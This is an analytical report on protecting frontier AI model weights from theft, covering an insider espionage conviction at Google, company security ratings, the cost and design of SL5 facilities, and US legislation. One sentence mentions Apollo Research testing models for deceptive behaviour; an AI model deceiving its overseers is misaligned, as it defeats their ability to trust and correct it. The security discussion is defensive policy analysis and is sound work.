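Google has already lost AI secrets to an insider. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had taken more than 2,000 pages about the computing systems Google uses to train and run its AI, including the design of its chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. The charges don't indicate that he took any model weights.

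According to the indictment, Ding began uploading files to a personal account in May 2022. He copied text into a notes application on his work laptop and converted it to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. Google first detected an upload in December 2023, about 19 months after he began. Ding told an investigator he had wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had no more of Google's material. Google found the earlier uploads only after it learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up.

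Most of the measures designed for weights would have been useless in Ding's case. If each page took up 50 kilobytes, 2,000 pages would come to 100 megabytes, or one twenty-thousandth of a 2-terabyte set of weights. With transfers limited to 1 megabyte a second, stealing the weights would take weeks, but Ding could have sent every page in under two minutes. Google would have needed to restrict access to the documents or monitor staff's use of them more closely, and either would have inconvenienced thousands of honest engineers.

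There seems to be no public account of what Google changed as a result of Ding's case. Its new framework appeared less than three months after the verdict, and several of the examples under Security Level 2+, particularly the insider-risk team, would be sensible responses to a case like his. But Google DeepMind doesn't link them to the case and says only that Security Level 2+ "may include" them. Google may also have had some of them for years, so they can't be counted as new security spending after the theft.

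In October 2026, press accounts described counter-espionage training at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Such training is useful because an intelligence service may find it easier to recruit an engineer than to break into a data centre. In Ding's case, prosecutors said a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at work. A colleague trained to recognise espionage might have refused or reported the request. Training is also one of the cheapest measures available. Two hours for 5,000 people would cost $2 million if their time cost $200 an hour, a figure chosen only for illustration.

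### What independent ratings measure

Stelling and her co-authors work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0 per cent if the company didn't mention the subject to 100 per cent if its commitment was exemplary. At least one researcher scored each framework, and two others checked the results for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

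Two of Stelling and colleagues' criteria come close to comparing companies on security alone. The first is whether a company states how well protected its models must be at each level of capability. Google and Meta scored 75 per cent each, and OpenAI scored 10 per cent. The second is whether the company describes its security measures. Amazon scored highest with 74 per cent, Microsoft scored 49, Anthropic and OpenAI 40 each, Meta 10 and xAI 0. Meta had therefore set a fairly clear target but said little about how it would reach it, while OpenAI had described its measures more fully than its targets. Google scored 25 per cent on a narrower question, whether it had shown that its measures were good enough for its targets.

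These scores are based on companies' documents and don't measure whether their security works. Amazon did well because it filled nearly three pages with details such as the encryption standards it uses. A company with excellent security but a short policy would score badly. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that a company may not do what it promised. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model and its tests) after committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

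The scores are also out of date, because they predate all three 2026 frameworks. xAI would presumably score above zero now that it names a standard and several controls. Meta might score lower on its targets, because the researchers credited it with a plan to restrict critical models to "a small number of experts", and its new framework is more permissive about continuing development.

The newer ratings from the Future of Life Institute are less useful here because each grade covers a company's whole safety framework, and none of the index's 37 indicators measures weight security separately. Seven experts gave Google a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. They also graded xAI on its older framework, from August 2025, because evidence collection ended on 3 June, before xAI published its new one.

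A California law could make the wording of these documents matter more than any grade. Stelling and colleagues point out that the state can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. It would be much easier to show that a developer broke a promise to reach SL4 by a certain date than a promise to do whatever is commercially practicable. Unless regulators also set a minimum, the fine gives companies a reason to promise less.

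### Spending, staff and delays

None of the three companies seems to have published what it spends on protecting weights, how many people do that work, or how long it has delayed any model to prevent theft. Members of Congress have written to ask for this kind of data. The closest thing to a headcount is in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), which lists an "AI Security Team" among its authors. The listing doesn't show how large the team is or how much of its time goes to protecting weights.

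Google's general security budget is large, but it is a poor measure of what the company spends on securing its AI lab. In August 2021 Google pledged more than $10 billion over five years for cybersecurity, or about $2 billion a year. It made that pledge more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and the money was also for work such as making open-source software safer. Google has to protect Gmail, its search engine and its cloud customers' data whether or not it trains frontier models. Its data centres also hold a competitor's model weights, because it hosts Claude for Anthropic.

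Google's spending on protecting model weights is the amount it would cut from its security budget if it gave up frontier AI and kept its other businesses. If it spent $2 billion a year on security, for example, and would still need $1.95 billion without frontier AI, protecting the weights would cost $50 million, or 2.5 per cent of the total. The true share could be much higher or lower, and only Google has the accounts to work it out. The same applies to Meta, which had billions of people's private messages and photographs to protect long before it had valuable models.

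Google's model weights may be better protected than those of a company that makes more visible sacrifices for security. After hackers in China broke in and stole intellectual property in 2009, Google spent years rebuilding how its staff access internal systems. It also designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so it depends less on partners than Anthropic does. Its models benefit from defences it had already bought for other reasons. A smaller developer would have to pay for those defences from scratch, so it would look more committed to lab security while it was still catching up.

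## Security Level 5: what it would cost and who has funded it

Google's security levels stop at SL4, and no developer is publicly known to have built a data centre to SL5, the level for withstanding top-priority operations by the most capable states. Most of the cost of SL5 would come years before anyone could be sure of needing it, so early spending would be good evidence of how seriously a government or developer takes theft by states. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed public account of what a developer would have to buy. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

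Their March 2026 draft assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They mainly envision the defender as a developer close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access, so it is more plausible that the company would take the model off the internet.

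### What SL5 would require

A developer would do all training and internal work with its protected models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the systems that handle weights directly would sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single facility, with hardware that caps how fast data can leave. Anthropic already limits outgoing data, but the SL5 cap must be very low because it has to prevent even an unnoticed theft attempt from succeeding.

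If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the developer wants copying them to take at least a year, the enclave can send out at most 63 kilobytes a second, or about 16,000 tokens of text. For ten years, the limit would be a tenth of that. A service that gives customers a million 4-kilobyte answers an hour needs about 18 times the one-year limit. Thiergart and colleagues do not set an exact limit, but they suggest ways to stay within one. For example, the developer could remove the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or let the model send out only plans for experiments, which weaker models outside would carry out.

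The cap also makes it hard to train one model at several sites. Enclaves can't connect to each other directly, so larger amounts of data would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make such training infeasible. A developer that now spreads its training runs over several data centres might need one much bigger site instead.

Protecting the weights even from an intruder who controls the host computer would require chips with features that current ones lack. Each chip would control access to its own memory, encrypt the data it sends to other chips and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for part of this protection, and Nvidia doesn't design the protection to stop physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* lists as a research goal even stronger hardware called "secure weight modules", which would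 guard weights where today's encrypted computing isn't good enough.

The buildings would follow many of the rules that US intelligence agencies apply to rooms for secret material. They would have no wireless devices or video conferencing and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Shielding would contain the faint electromagnetic signals that computers give off, because a capable state can extract information from them. Racks holding protected models would have a second shield that weakens most of these signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

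Very few people could get near the weights. Only staff in the highest of five vetting tiers could enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Researchers couldn't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because every program would first have to be tested and cryptographically signed. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a determined state, and think the government might have to help.

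Their standard contains 43 controls, which adapt a widely used catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

| Kind of control | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Networks and communications | 11 | Hardware caps the data leaving an enclave |
| Supply chain | 9 | Staff inspect parts for tampering |
| Buying and developing systems | 5 | Contracts for chips specify security features |
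| System integrity | 5 | Chips run only signed code |
| Access and information flow | 4 | Two people authorise operations on weights |
| Buildings | 3 | Every secure entrance has interlocking doors |
| Vetting of staff | 3 | The company rescreens top-tier staff every 13 months |
| Other | 3 | A programme watches for insider threats |

The 43 controls in the SL5 draft cover only measures that take years to prepare, so their number isn't directly comparable with the 262 controls in RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026). A developer would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards, which Thiergart and colleagues have not yet mapped in detail.

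### Why chips and buildings need years of notice

Chip designers have to include security features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. An AI developer that asks for them later has to wait for another generation of chips. Developers also need enough influence over the manufacturer to get the features included, which is easier for a very large customer.

Builders can put shielding and dedicated power filters into a new data centre fairly easily, but adding them later could mean shutting down halls full of working chips. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Grunewald and Brass Gershovich find that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes the only way to get it. Data centres under construction in 2026 will probably still be in use in 2029, so leaving these features out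 limits a developer's security options then.

The task force therefore wants the parts of SL5 that take a long time to prepare to be ready by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could reach the full level within six months of deciding to.

### What the published estimates cover

The only published figure for building SL5 facilities seems to be "tens of billions", from Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Nevo, who also co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, proposes a two-to-three-year national effort led by the White House. It would cover software, hardware, staff vetting, buildings and support such as intelligence sharing, but Nevo gives a price only for the buildings. Government hackers would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them.

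He wants the government to first study whether existing sites could be converted, then pay for small pilot facilities that run finished models but can't train new ones, and only then build at full scale. The government would own the large facilities, and companies would help operate them, as they do at some national laboratories.

Nevo doesn't explain how he arrived at tens of billions or whether the figure includes the chips. If it does, most of the money would buy an ordinary data centre that somebody might have built anyway. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) puts the Stargate data centre in the United Arab Emirates at $30 billion. If SL5 added 20 per cent (an invented figure) to the cost of such a site, the security would cost $6 billion.

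For comparison, Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion on computing from Google. "Tens of billions" could mean $20 billion to $90 billion, or 18 to 81 per cent of that commitment, and the hypothetical $6 billion would be about 5 per cent. The largest developers could afford the lower figures, but $6 billion would far exceed any sum that one of them has disclosed spending to protect its own weights.

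Construction delays would add to the cost of SL5. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, a study of where to build AI data centres, estimates that opening a year late costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime. The study considers delays from slow permits and grid connections, not from security work. If the cost rises in proportion to power, and SL5 construction took an extra year, a site the size of OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, which draws about 295 megawatts, would lose about $1.5 billion. That estimate excludes what a developer would lose by falling behind its rivals.

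Lost research time might cost more than the buildings, but nobody has published a figure for it. Thiergart, who leads the effort to make SL5 possible, said in a May 2025 talk, *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, that the strict compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on AI companies. If SL5 slowed a developer's research by 10 per cent, the company would lose about five weeks of progress every year. By comparison, Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks affected a single training run.

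Thiergart's group has tried to keep this cost down. Most research would happen on the wider isolated network, where staff and AI agents can run experimental code more freely than in the enclaves. Thiergart said in 2025 that engineers wouldn't agree to move to the desert to be near their data centres. The standard lets them work from an office in San Francisco if the office meets the SL5 rules and connects over encrypted links. But the group still doesn't know whether long-distance links can withstand an attack by a capable state.

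Investigating a suspected break-in would also be expensive, because stopping the machines wastes computing time. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, says this complicates the decision about how to respond. Anthropic's computing cost about $280 million a week in early 2026, so halting all of it for a day would waste about $40 million.

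There is no credible estimate of the total cost of SL5. A useful estimate would include the extra cost of secure buildings and chips, the cost of vetting and guarding, and the value of the research and sales that a developer would give up. Nevo's figure may cover only the buildings and chips, and it may also include a lot of ordinary construction.

### RAND's priority measures since 2024

Before SL5, developers could take seven cheaper priority measures that RAND considered little used but feasible within a year in May 2024. RAND had some inside knowledge from interviewing eight senior security staff at frontier developers.

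In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, that a few might have some SL4 measures, and that some were much further behind. She said researchers still sometimes kept model weights on their own laptops, which doesn't meet even SL2. These were her own estimates and she didn't name the companies, but the estimates deserve some credence because she was working with the companies' security teams at the time.

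By late 2026 the public evidence on each measure was as follows:

| RAND's measure | Public evidence of adoption |
|---|---|
| Keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems | Partial. Anthropic has restricted clusters, but Claude also runs in three cloud companies' data centres |
| Let fewer people reach the weights | Partial. Anthropic requires a second person's approval but gives no head count, and OpenAI's position is unclear |
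| Harden the routes to the weights against copying | Fairly good at two companies. Anthropic caps outgoing data, and OpenAI has cut its training clusters off from the internet |
| Pay outsiders to attack the defences | Partial. OpenAI rewards people who report flaws and has announced a sprint with an outside firm, while Anthropic's auditors reviewed an early design |
| Build overlapping layers of defence | Hard to judge. Anthropic reported more than 100 controls, without showing how independent they are |
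| Run a programme against insider threats | Partial. Google lists a dedicated team as an example, and OpenAI's security team found a hidden recording device |
| Use confidential computing | Unclear. The technology is on sale, and OpenAI reported adding encryption without saying which kind |

Developers have done more than they had in 2024, but the table doesn't show that any of the seven is in wide use. Most of the specific evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also publish the most about their security.

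RAND was probably too optimistic about confidential computing, which its own full study had found unready. Developers can now buy a version of it. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a system that releases the key to a model's encrypted weights only after a machine proves it is running approved software. Nvidia acknowledges that this doesn't protect against flaws in the application itself or in networks and storage outside the protected hardware. The page is a supplier's description of its own product and doesn't establish that frontier developers use it for their main models.

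A lack of time no longer explains the gaps in the other six measures. In August 2026, RAND estimated that a company could put RAND's whole SL3 framework in place in six to 12 months. The framework covers 31 attack routes that criminals or insiders could feasibly use, so it goes further than the short list of 2024. If both estimates are about right, any developer that still lacked the basic measures in late 2026 had had more than twice the time it needed, and presumably gave other work priority.

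### Who has paid for the work so far

Charitable money has paid for much of the published thinking about SL5. Gifts from RAND's supporters funded RAND (2024), the study that defined the five levels. RAND used its own operating income, along with philanthropic gifts and grants, to fund its SL3 framework and a design for SL5 data centres that it also published in August 2026. RAND does not name the donors or give the amounts in its funding statements.

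The SL5 Task Force also began as charitable work. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes it as a project inside a 501(c)(3), a US tax-exempt charity. It had about 40 members in May 2025, and by March 2026 its technical group alone had about 100. It hasn't published a budget in the standard. Thiergart now runs a "tech lab" called Security Level 5, according to her profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The lab is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. This is the closest publicly known work to building an SL5 facility, and it isn't clear who is paying for it.

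Developers have contributed staff time. The standard's acknowledgements include Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Dane Stuckey of OpenAI, two of the most senior security staff at those companies, as well as former security chiefs from Google. Being listed doesn't mean that they endorse all of the standard, much less that their employers will pay for it. If 100 specialists each gave 40 hours worth $200 an hour (both figures are invented), they contributed $800,000 of time, or 0.004% of $20 billion. Anthropic's restricted clusters must have cost far more, but Anthropic hasn't claimed that they meet SL5.

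People from several security start-ups helped too, including Irregular, Tinfoil and Lucid Computing. Thiergart and colleagues thank Irregular's chief technology officer, among others. Some of these firms could profit if SL5 became a requirement, which gives them a reason both to invest in it early and to favour demanding standards. The standard gives no sums for these firms either.

The US government has so far helped with standards. NIST (2026) put Thiergart's standard, RAND's SL3 work and a CAISI framework on the agenda of a July workshop. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert, reports that NIST has also released a draft analysis of gaps in AI data centre security. This work makes later spending easier to specify, but it costs a tiny fraction of what a building would.

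### Whether SL5 would arrive too late

The dates in the standard are an argument against relying on it, because SL5 could arrive too late. Thiergart and colleagues designed it chiefly for a developer whose models do nearly all of its AI research. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and Amodei's remark in January 2026 that AI might be only one to two years from building its successor on its own. On Amodei's timing, AI would reach that point between January 2027 and January 2028. If SL5 becomes available at the end of 2029, a developer could go two or three years without the protection when it needed it most. Thiergart said in 2025 that the work was "probably about three years late".

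More money might not be enough to reach Security Level 5. Designing a new chip takes years whatever the budget, and Thiergart and colleagues list the availability of suitable chips as an open question. Thiergart considers US security clearances too slow for the industry, and many of its technical staff aren't American citizens. A company that accepted these burdens alone would also give its competitors an advantage.

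A developer that pays for SL5 might still not be fully protected. IAPS notes that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. The standard also requires developers to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, which nobody can yet do reliably against a sophisticated adversary. An executive could reasonably conclude that reaching SL4 soon is worth more than reaching SL5 in 2029.

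Nevo replies that the country should fund the work needed to make SL5 possible without committing to use it. Designing chips, developing tools and building pilot sites needn't slow anyone's research, and the restrictions would begin only if models became important enough to justify them.

Suppose that adding the slow items to a $30 billion site costs 2 per cent ($600 million) during construction and 15 per cent ($4.5 billion) afterwards. Paying early is then worthwhile if the chance of needing SL5 is above about 13 per cent. That threshold is lower if retrofitting would also put the site out of action for months. The 2 and 15 per cent figures are invented, and the claim that preparation is cheap depends on them. IAPS supports the claim that adding the items later costs more, but not the size of the difference.

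Some SL5 protection may be available sooner than the standard's dates suggest. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that a developer or government could build an SL5 facility today with proven technology, if the facility only ran finished models. The design uses data diodes, devices that physically let information flow in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. The facility would have limited connections and fixed software, and very few people could enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This partly answers Thiergart's 2025 question of whether a developer could run models for users at SL5 at all.

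But such a facility protects a model only after training. Nevo suggests using pilot sites in an emergency, to house models that turn out to be dangerous once they are finished. By then the weights may have spent months in an ordinary data centre, and a spy who copied them there would still have the copy after the developer moved the original. Protecting a model from the beginning requires a secure training site, which is the expensive and slow part.

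Preparing for SL5 also costs much less than putting it into effect. A developer could pay for shielded buildings and better chips, then decide every year that it wasn't yet time to disconnect its models and restrict its researchers. Even if it acted at once, it would need at least six months' warning. To convince outsiders that it would go through with the change, a company could name the model capability that would trigger it and let an independent evaluator decide when a model has reached that capability.

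The RAND design and the chip contracts look like the best early purchases for governments and developers that doubt the full programme. A small inference site would show actual costs, and it would be useful for sensitive government work even if no larger site were built. Chip requirements have to be set before a pilot produces results, because a feature left out of one generation of chips may not be ready by the 2029 target.

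## Congress: what it has authorised and what it has funded

Congress would have to fund any US government purchase of an SL5 pilot site or more secure chips. Since December 2024 it has passed several provisions on AI security, and its members have proposed many more. Most of them require an agency to write a policy, a standard or a report. Congress has provided very little money to protect private developers' model weights.

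### Authorisation and appropriation

Congress normally acts twice before an agency can spend money on something new. An authorisation permits or orders the activity and often sets a maximum sum. An appropriation then lets the agency draw the money from the Treasury. The Senate's defence policy bill for 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *S. 4784* (2026), has the stated purpose "To authorize appropriations". The defence spending bill for the same year, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), uses the words "the following sums are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury".

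Only the appropriation counts as payment. Suppose Congress authorises $50 million a year to help developers secure their weights and then appropriates $5 million. The agency can spend only the $5 million. If Congress appropriates nothing, the agency may still have to do the work Congress ordered, but it has to take staff off other work. That still uses the agency's resources, though it can limit this by assigning two people instead of twenty.

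Most federal AI law passes as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy act, and Congress sometimes authorises large sums in it. The act for 2026 authorised $150 million a year for two years to restrict American investment in sensitive technologies in China and similar countries. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, calculates that this is about nine times the yearly amount the Treasury requested for such a programme in early 2024. The act for 2025 authorised over $3 billion to replace Chinese equipment in American telecoms networks, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024). The telecoms money is a fairly close precedent for lab security because it helps secure privately owned networks. There is no comparable public sum for protecting AI developers.

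The table covers fiscal years 2025 to 2027. (The US fiscal year starts in October, so 2027 began on 1 October 2026.)

| Fiscal year and provision | Status | Public money attached | Does it protect private developers' weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: legal basis for the National Security Agency's AI Security Center | Enacted | None identified | Indirectly, through advice |
| 2026: section 6601, NSA guidance against theft | Enacted 18 December 2025 | None named | Yes, but only through advice |
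| 2026: section 1512, security policy for the Pentagon's AI | Enacted 18 December 2025 | None identified | No |
| 2026: section 1513, security rules for AI the Pentagon buys | Enacted 18 December 2025 | None identified | Partly, where a developer supplies the Pentagon |
| 2026: CAISI | Funded | Up to $10 million | Indirectly, through standards and testing |
| 2026: Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Not enacted as a separate law as of January 2026 | None appropriated | Yes, through a playbook |
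| 2027: larger budget for CAISI | Requested | $28 million | Indirectly |
| 2027: NDAA | Passed the House and a Senate committee; final text under negotiation in November 2026 | None identified for lab security | Mostly concerns the Pentagon's own systems |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | None appropriated | Possibly, through required safety frameworks |

### CAISI's ten million dollars

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI models for the Commerce Department, is the only entry with a definite amount of public money behind it. The congressional agreement for 2026, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, required NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement and allowed "up to" $10 million for expanding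 that work through CAISI. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which lawmakers sought more money for the following year, describes the $10 million as allocated to CAISI. NIST now puts CAISI's budget at $11.0 million, and it isn't clear where the additional $1 million came from.

Neither figure is a budget for lab security, because CAISI spends much of its effort testing what models can do and Congress didn't reserve any of the money for protecting weights. If a fifth of the $10 million went to protecting weights (a share chosen for illustration), that $2 million would pay for five security engineers at the $400,000 salary used in earlier examples.

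Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion in total, more than double the $831.9 million that the administration had requested. The request, set out in the budget submission that NIST (2025) sent to Congress, would have cut the agency's funding by about $628 million. The agency's March presentation, *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), shows that its main research account rose by $392 million, while the part of that account that pays for laboratory programmes fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. The account's increase went entirely to earmarks, which are outside projects picked by members of Congress. These received $405.3 million, about 40 times the most that Congress allowed for CAISI.

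For 2027 the administration wants to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million while cutting NIST's laboratories overall. NIST's June edition of *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) lists the purposes of the increase as faster innovation, wider adoption of American AI abroad and dominance over foreign competitors. Better lab security might serve the last of these, but so would many other things. The House's draft gives NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the $729.2 million requested, but these totals don't show whether CAISI would get its full increase.

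CAISI's existence also depends on the executive branch, because Congress hasn't given it a permanent basis in law. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill from February, would do that. CAISI would then be harder to abolish, but it would still need an appropriation each year.

### The NSA playbook, from bill to law

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps to defend American government networks. It knows how capable states steal data, partly from its own intelligence work. Congress gave the agency's AI Security Center a basis in law in the defence act for 2025. Some members then wanted the centre to write a plan for protecting AI developers.

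Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) on 11 June 2025. It would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" against theft of advanced AI. The playbook would have identified weak points in data centres and at leading developers, the assets that would do the most harm if stolen, and ways to detect and stop an attack. According to a summary by congress.wiki (2025), a site that explains bills, it would also have covered when the government might need to become heavily involved, and included a hypothetical plan for building highly secure AI systems under government control. Nevo's proposal for government-owned secure sites would need such planning.

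Two members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, the Republican Todd Young and the Democrat Mark Kelly, introduced a Senate version of the House bill. FedScoop reported that they wanted the NSA to prepare for threats before those threats materialised. Their bill set a deadline for the agency to report to the congressional intelligence committees, according to congress.wiki's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025). The House bill hadn't become law by January 2026, when AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal (*Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, 2025).

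Congress enacted a narrower version of an AI security playbook that the intelligence committees had put into their yearly authorisation bill. ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, described the playbook as covering model weights, insider threats and clearances. Congress passed the intelligence bill as one division of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The surviving provision is section 6601, whose text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025). It requires the NSA to develop and publish "security guidance" to defend AI from theft by hostile states. The NSA must identify vulnerabilities, which parts of AI development would most help a hostile state, and strategies for detecting attacks and recovering from them.

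The change from a playbook to guidance is mostly one of name, but three other changes matter. First, the law doesn't ask for the plan for government-run AI. Second, it doesn't mention insiders, staff vetting or weights, though the NSA could cover the first two and weights would plainly help a rival state. Third, section 6601 has no deadline, although Congress set deadlines for similar work elsewhere in the same act. It gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for its own AI and required a report on it by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

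Section 6601 does not specify an amount either. This may not matter much, because writing guidance is cheap. If 15 analysts worked on it for a year at $250,000 each (both figures invented), it would cost the NSA under $4 million, which the agency could presumably cover from its existing budget. The NSA's director may, but need not, provide computing resources to companies and researchers who work with the agency on AI security. The section offers developers no other material help.

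It is unclear whether the NSA has produced the guidance. The director may share it at a classified level with whichever companies he considers appropriate, so it could exist without the public knowing. Classified guidance would be less useful to a developer whose engineers mostly lack clearances. The NSA's most visible AI work in 2026 has been its part in the government's voluntary model-testing programme, described in DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

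Even excellent guidance from the NSA would leave developers to implement it at their own expense. Thiergart's SL5 standard and RAND's SL3 framework already set out in some detail what developers should do. The NSA could add valuable knowledge of which attacks states use and which defences stop them. But a company that had read the guidance would still have to choose between slowing its researchers down and ignoring the advice, and nothing in section 6601 eases that trade-off.

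### Rules for the Pentagon's suppliers

The provision most likely to make developers spend money is section 1513 of the same act. It requires the Pentagon to develop a framework for the physical and digital security of the AI it acquires, then write that framework into its purchasing rules and its certification programme for contractors. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, a legal commentary, explains that this would bind contractors who develop, run, store or host AI for the Pentagon, and that the protection extends to model weights. A developer that wants Pentagon contracts would have to comply, initially at its own expense. It could recover some of that expense through higher prices, and taxpayers would then be paying for lab security that has no line in the budget.

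The protection this framework offers depends on which copies of the weights it covers. A developer might put one copy on a well-guarded government network and leave an identical copy on its ordinary commercial servers. If the framework covers only the government copy, a thief can take the commercial one. Covering the developer's own laboratories too would bring the framework close to a general security requirement for any company that sells frontier models to the military. The Pentagon also has to weigh costs against benefits when it sets the requirements, so it could keep them mild.

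Congress wrote most of the act's other AI security provisions to protect the government as a user of AI. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) lists seven that could, in Apollo's view, speed up work on AI security. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and is mainly concerned with whether the military can trust the models it uses. Of the seven, only section 6601 is mainly about stopping foreign states from stealing AI. An earlier draft of the act also included a public-private partnership to protect highly capable AI, which GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists as section 1621. Neither Apollo nor Kraus mentions it as part of the final act, so negotiators probably dropped it.

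### The unfinished act for 2027

By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the FY2027 NDAA and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). The AI items in the committee's *FY2027 NDAA Executive Summary* mostly concern the Pentagon's own systems, including security standards for its AI agents. The committee's bill would also create grants to help small contractors pay for security certification. Congress is therefore willing in principle to help pay for companies' security, though small contractors are very different from frontier AI developers.

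Individual members have gone further. In June Representative Pat Harrigan submitted an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) that would have the Pentagon prepare strategies to protect model weights and "core insights" from hostile states. The Pentagon would also study whether to borrow from the rules for nuclear secrets, and whether to run its own secure project to build highly advanced AI. The amendment specifies no sum, and it isn't clear whether the House adopted it. A bill before Congress would make theft of weights a "covered incident" for companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon. In the Senate, Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an amendment on collaboration against AI security threats. The Senate's *Text of Amendments* records that it was left to "lie on the table", so senators hadn't voted on it but could take it up later.

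None of this had become law by mid-November. Negotiators were still working on the final 2027 defence act when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* appeared. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described both the act and the Pentagon's funding as uncertain. It also described a growing risk of a year-long continuing resolution, a stopgap that largely extends the previous year's funding. Agencies generally can't start new programmes under one, so even a good provision on lab security might get no new money until late 2027.

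### Khanna's letters to five developers

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Alper reports that Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access their model weights, and for details of their defences. He argued that US security had never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a few companies.

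The companies didn't immediately respond to Alper's request for comment, and no reply to Khanna seems to have become public since. They may have answered privately. They would have good reason to, since publishing a full list of attempted break-ins would let attackers work out which ones had gone unnoticed.

Sen. Banks (2026) had already published letters to nine AI companies on 30 April, asking how they detect Chinese espionage, how they handle insider threats and whether they could stop Chinese agents from stealing their models. Such a letter takes a few days of staff time, and a company can ignore it at little risk if the member of Congress who wrote it is in the minority. Khanna couldn't issue a subpoena on his own in September. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, so if the select committee continues and he leads it, he could ask again with the power to demand answers. The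 most useful answers would include how much each company spends on protecting weights and how many people do the work.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the most ambitious pending bill on frontier AI. Its main sponsors are Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, joined by four other members from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after publishing a discussion draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees and lists no later action.

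Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, writes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) that the bill would set up federal oversight of frontier models, with mandatory safety frameworks, independent outside assurance and enforcement powers. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the June draft would also have required large developers to report critical safety incidents to CAISI.

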